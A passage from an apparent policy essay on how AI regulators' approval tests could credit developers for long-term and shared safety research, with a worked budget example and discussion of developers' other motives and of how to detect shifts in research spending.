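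Some of this research would also require access to the most capable AI models. A regulator could make this access for independent researchers a condition of approval, which would be easy to check, and let the funder choose the research questions.

A simpler approach is to require developers to spend a minimum share of their safety budget on long-term research. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that employers often use restrictions when they can't measure performance well enough to reward it. But a developer could meet a spending rule by relabelling ordinary product work, so the regulator would still need someone to judge what counted as research.

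### Credit for results that developers share

A regulator could also credit dynamic benefits only when the developer shares its results. Sharing increases the benefit, since a method that one company keeps secret protects only that company's users. It also makes the benefit easier to verify, because outsiders can repeat the experiments and rivals can report whether they use the method.

Suppose the flaw-finding developer's research would yield 2 units of safety per unit spent if every company used it, but only 0.8 if the developer kept it secret. If sharing the research also raised the portion of the benefit that a regulator could verify from 20% to 50%, the credit per unit spent would rise from 0.16 to 1.0. That is slightly more than the 0.9 for static work, so the developer would have a reason to do the research and share it.

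The developer would lose any commercial advantage from the research, and might choose projects with no commercial value or do less research overall. The credit has to be worth more than the lost advantage, which is more likely for research on rare catastrophes than for research that makes a product more reliable, since customers already pay for reliability.

Some results are also dangerous to publish. A full description of a filter against bioweapons could help people get around it, and details of a company's security could help thieves. The developer could share such results privately with other developers and government testers, and still earn the credit if these reviewers confirmed the results were useful. A regulator that required publication would discourage some of the most valuable security work.

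### How much approval matters to developers

A developer has reasons besides approval to invest in safety. Its founders and staff may want to prevent disasters whether or not doing so helps win approval, its customers may demand reliable products, and an accident could ruin its reputation. Holmstrom and Milgrom's result about flat fees depends on the worker being willing to do some work without a specific reward, as many safety researchers are. Anthropic set its roadmap goals even though no regulator offered credit for them.

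To include such motives in the budget example, suppose a developer gives weight w to the safety it produces and 1 − w to the credit it receives. A unit of static work is then worth 0.9 × (1 − w) + 1 × w to the developer, and a unit of dynamic work is worth 0.4 × (1 − w) + 2 × w. The two are equal when w is one third. A developer that cares about real safety more than half as much as it cares about credit will fund the more useful dynamic work even under the regulator's flawed test.

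This objection shows that imperfect tests need not ruin long-term research, but other motives don't always favour such work. Customers reward safety they can see, so they also encourage static benefits. In Tsoy's model, companies pay for safer AI because accidents cost them money, so they have no reason to fund research whose benefits go to others. A developer short of cash may also cut its long-term research first, whatever its founders believe.

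The tests would also influence developers' budgets more if governments made approval compulsory. A badly designed test has little effect on a developer's budget while the developer can release its models without approval. If the developer could not sell its main product without passing the test, even sincere managers would find it hard to protect research that did not count towards passing.

A regulator could check whether a test was drawing investment away from long-term safety work. Before introducing the test, it could require developers to report confidentially how they divide their safety staff, money and computing power between work due to finish within a year and longer work, then look for a shift after the test began. It could also introduce credit for one area of long-term research before the others and see whether that area grew faster, much as Budish and colleagues compared blood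 cancers with other cancers. Evaluators would have to check how developers classified their work, since developers would soon learn which category the regulator preferred.
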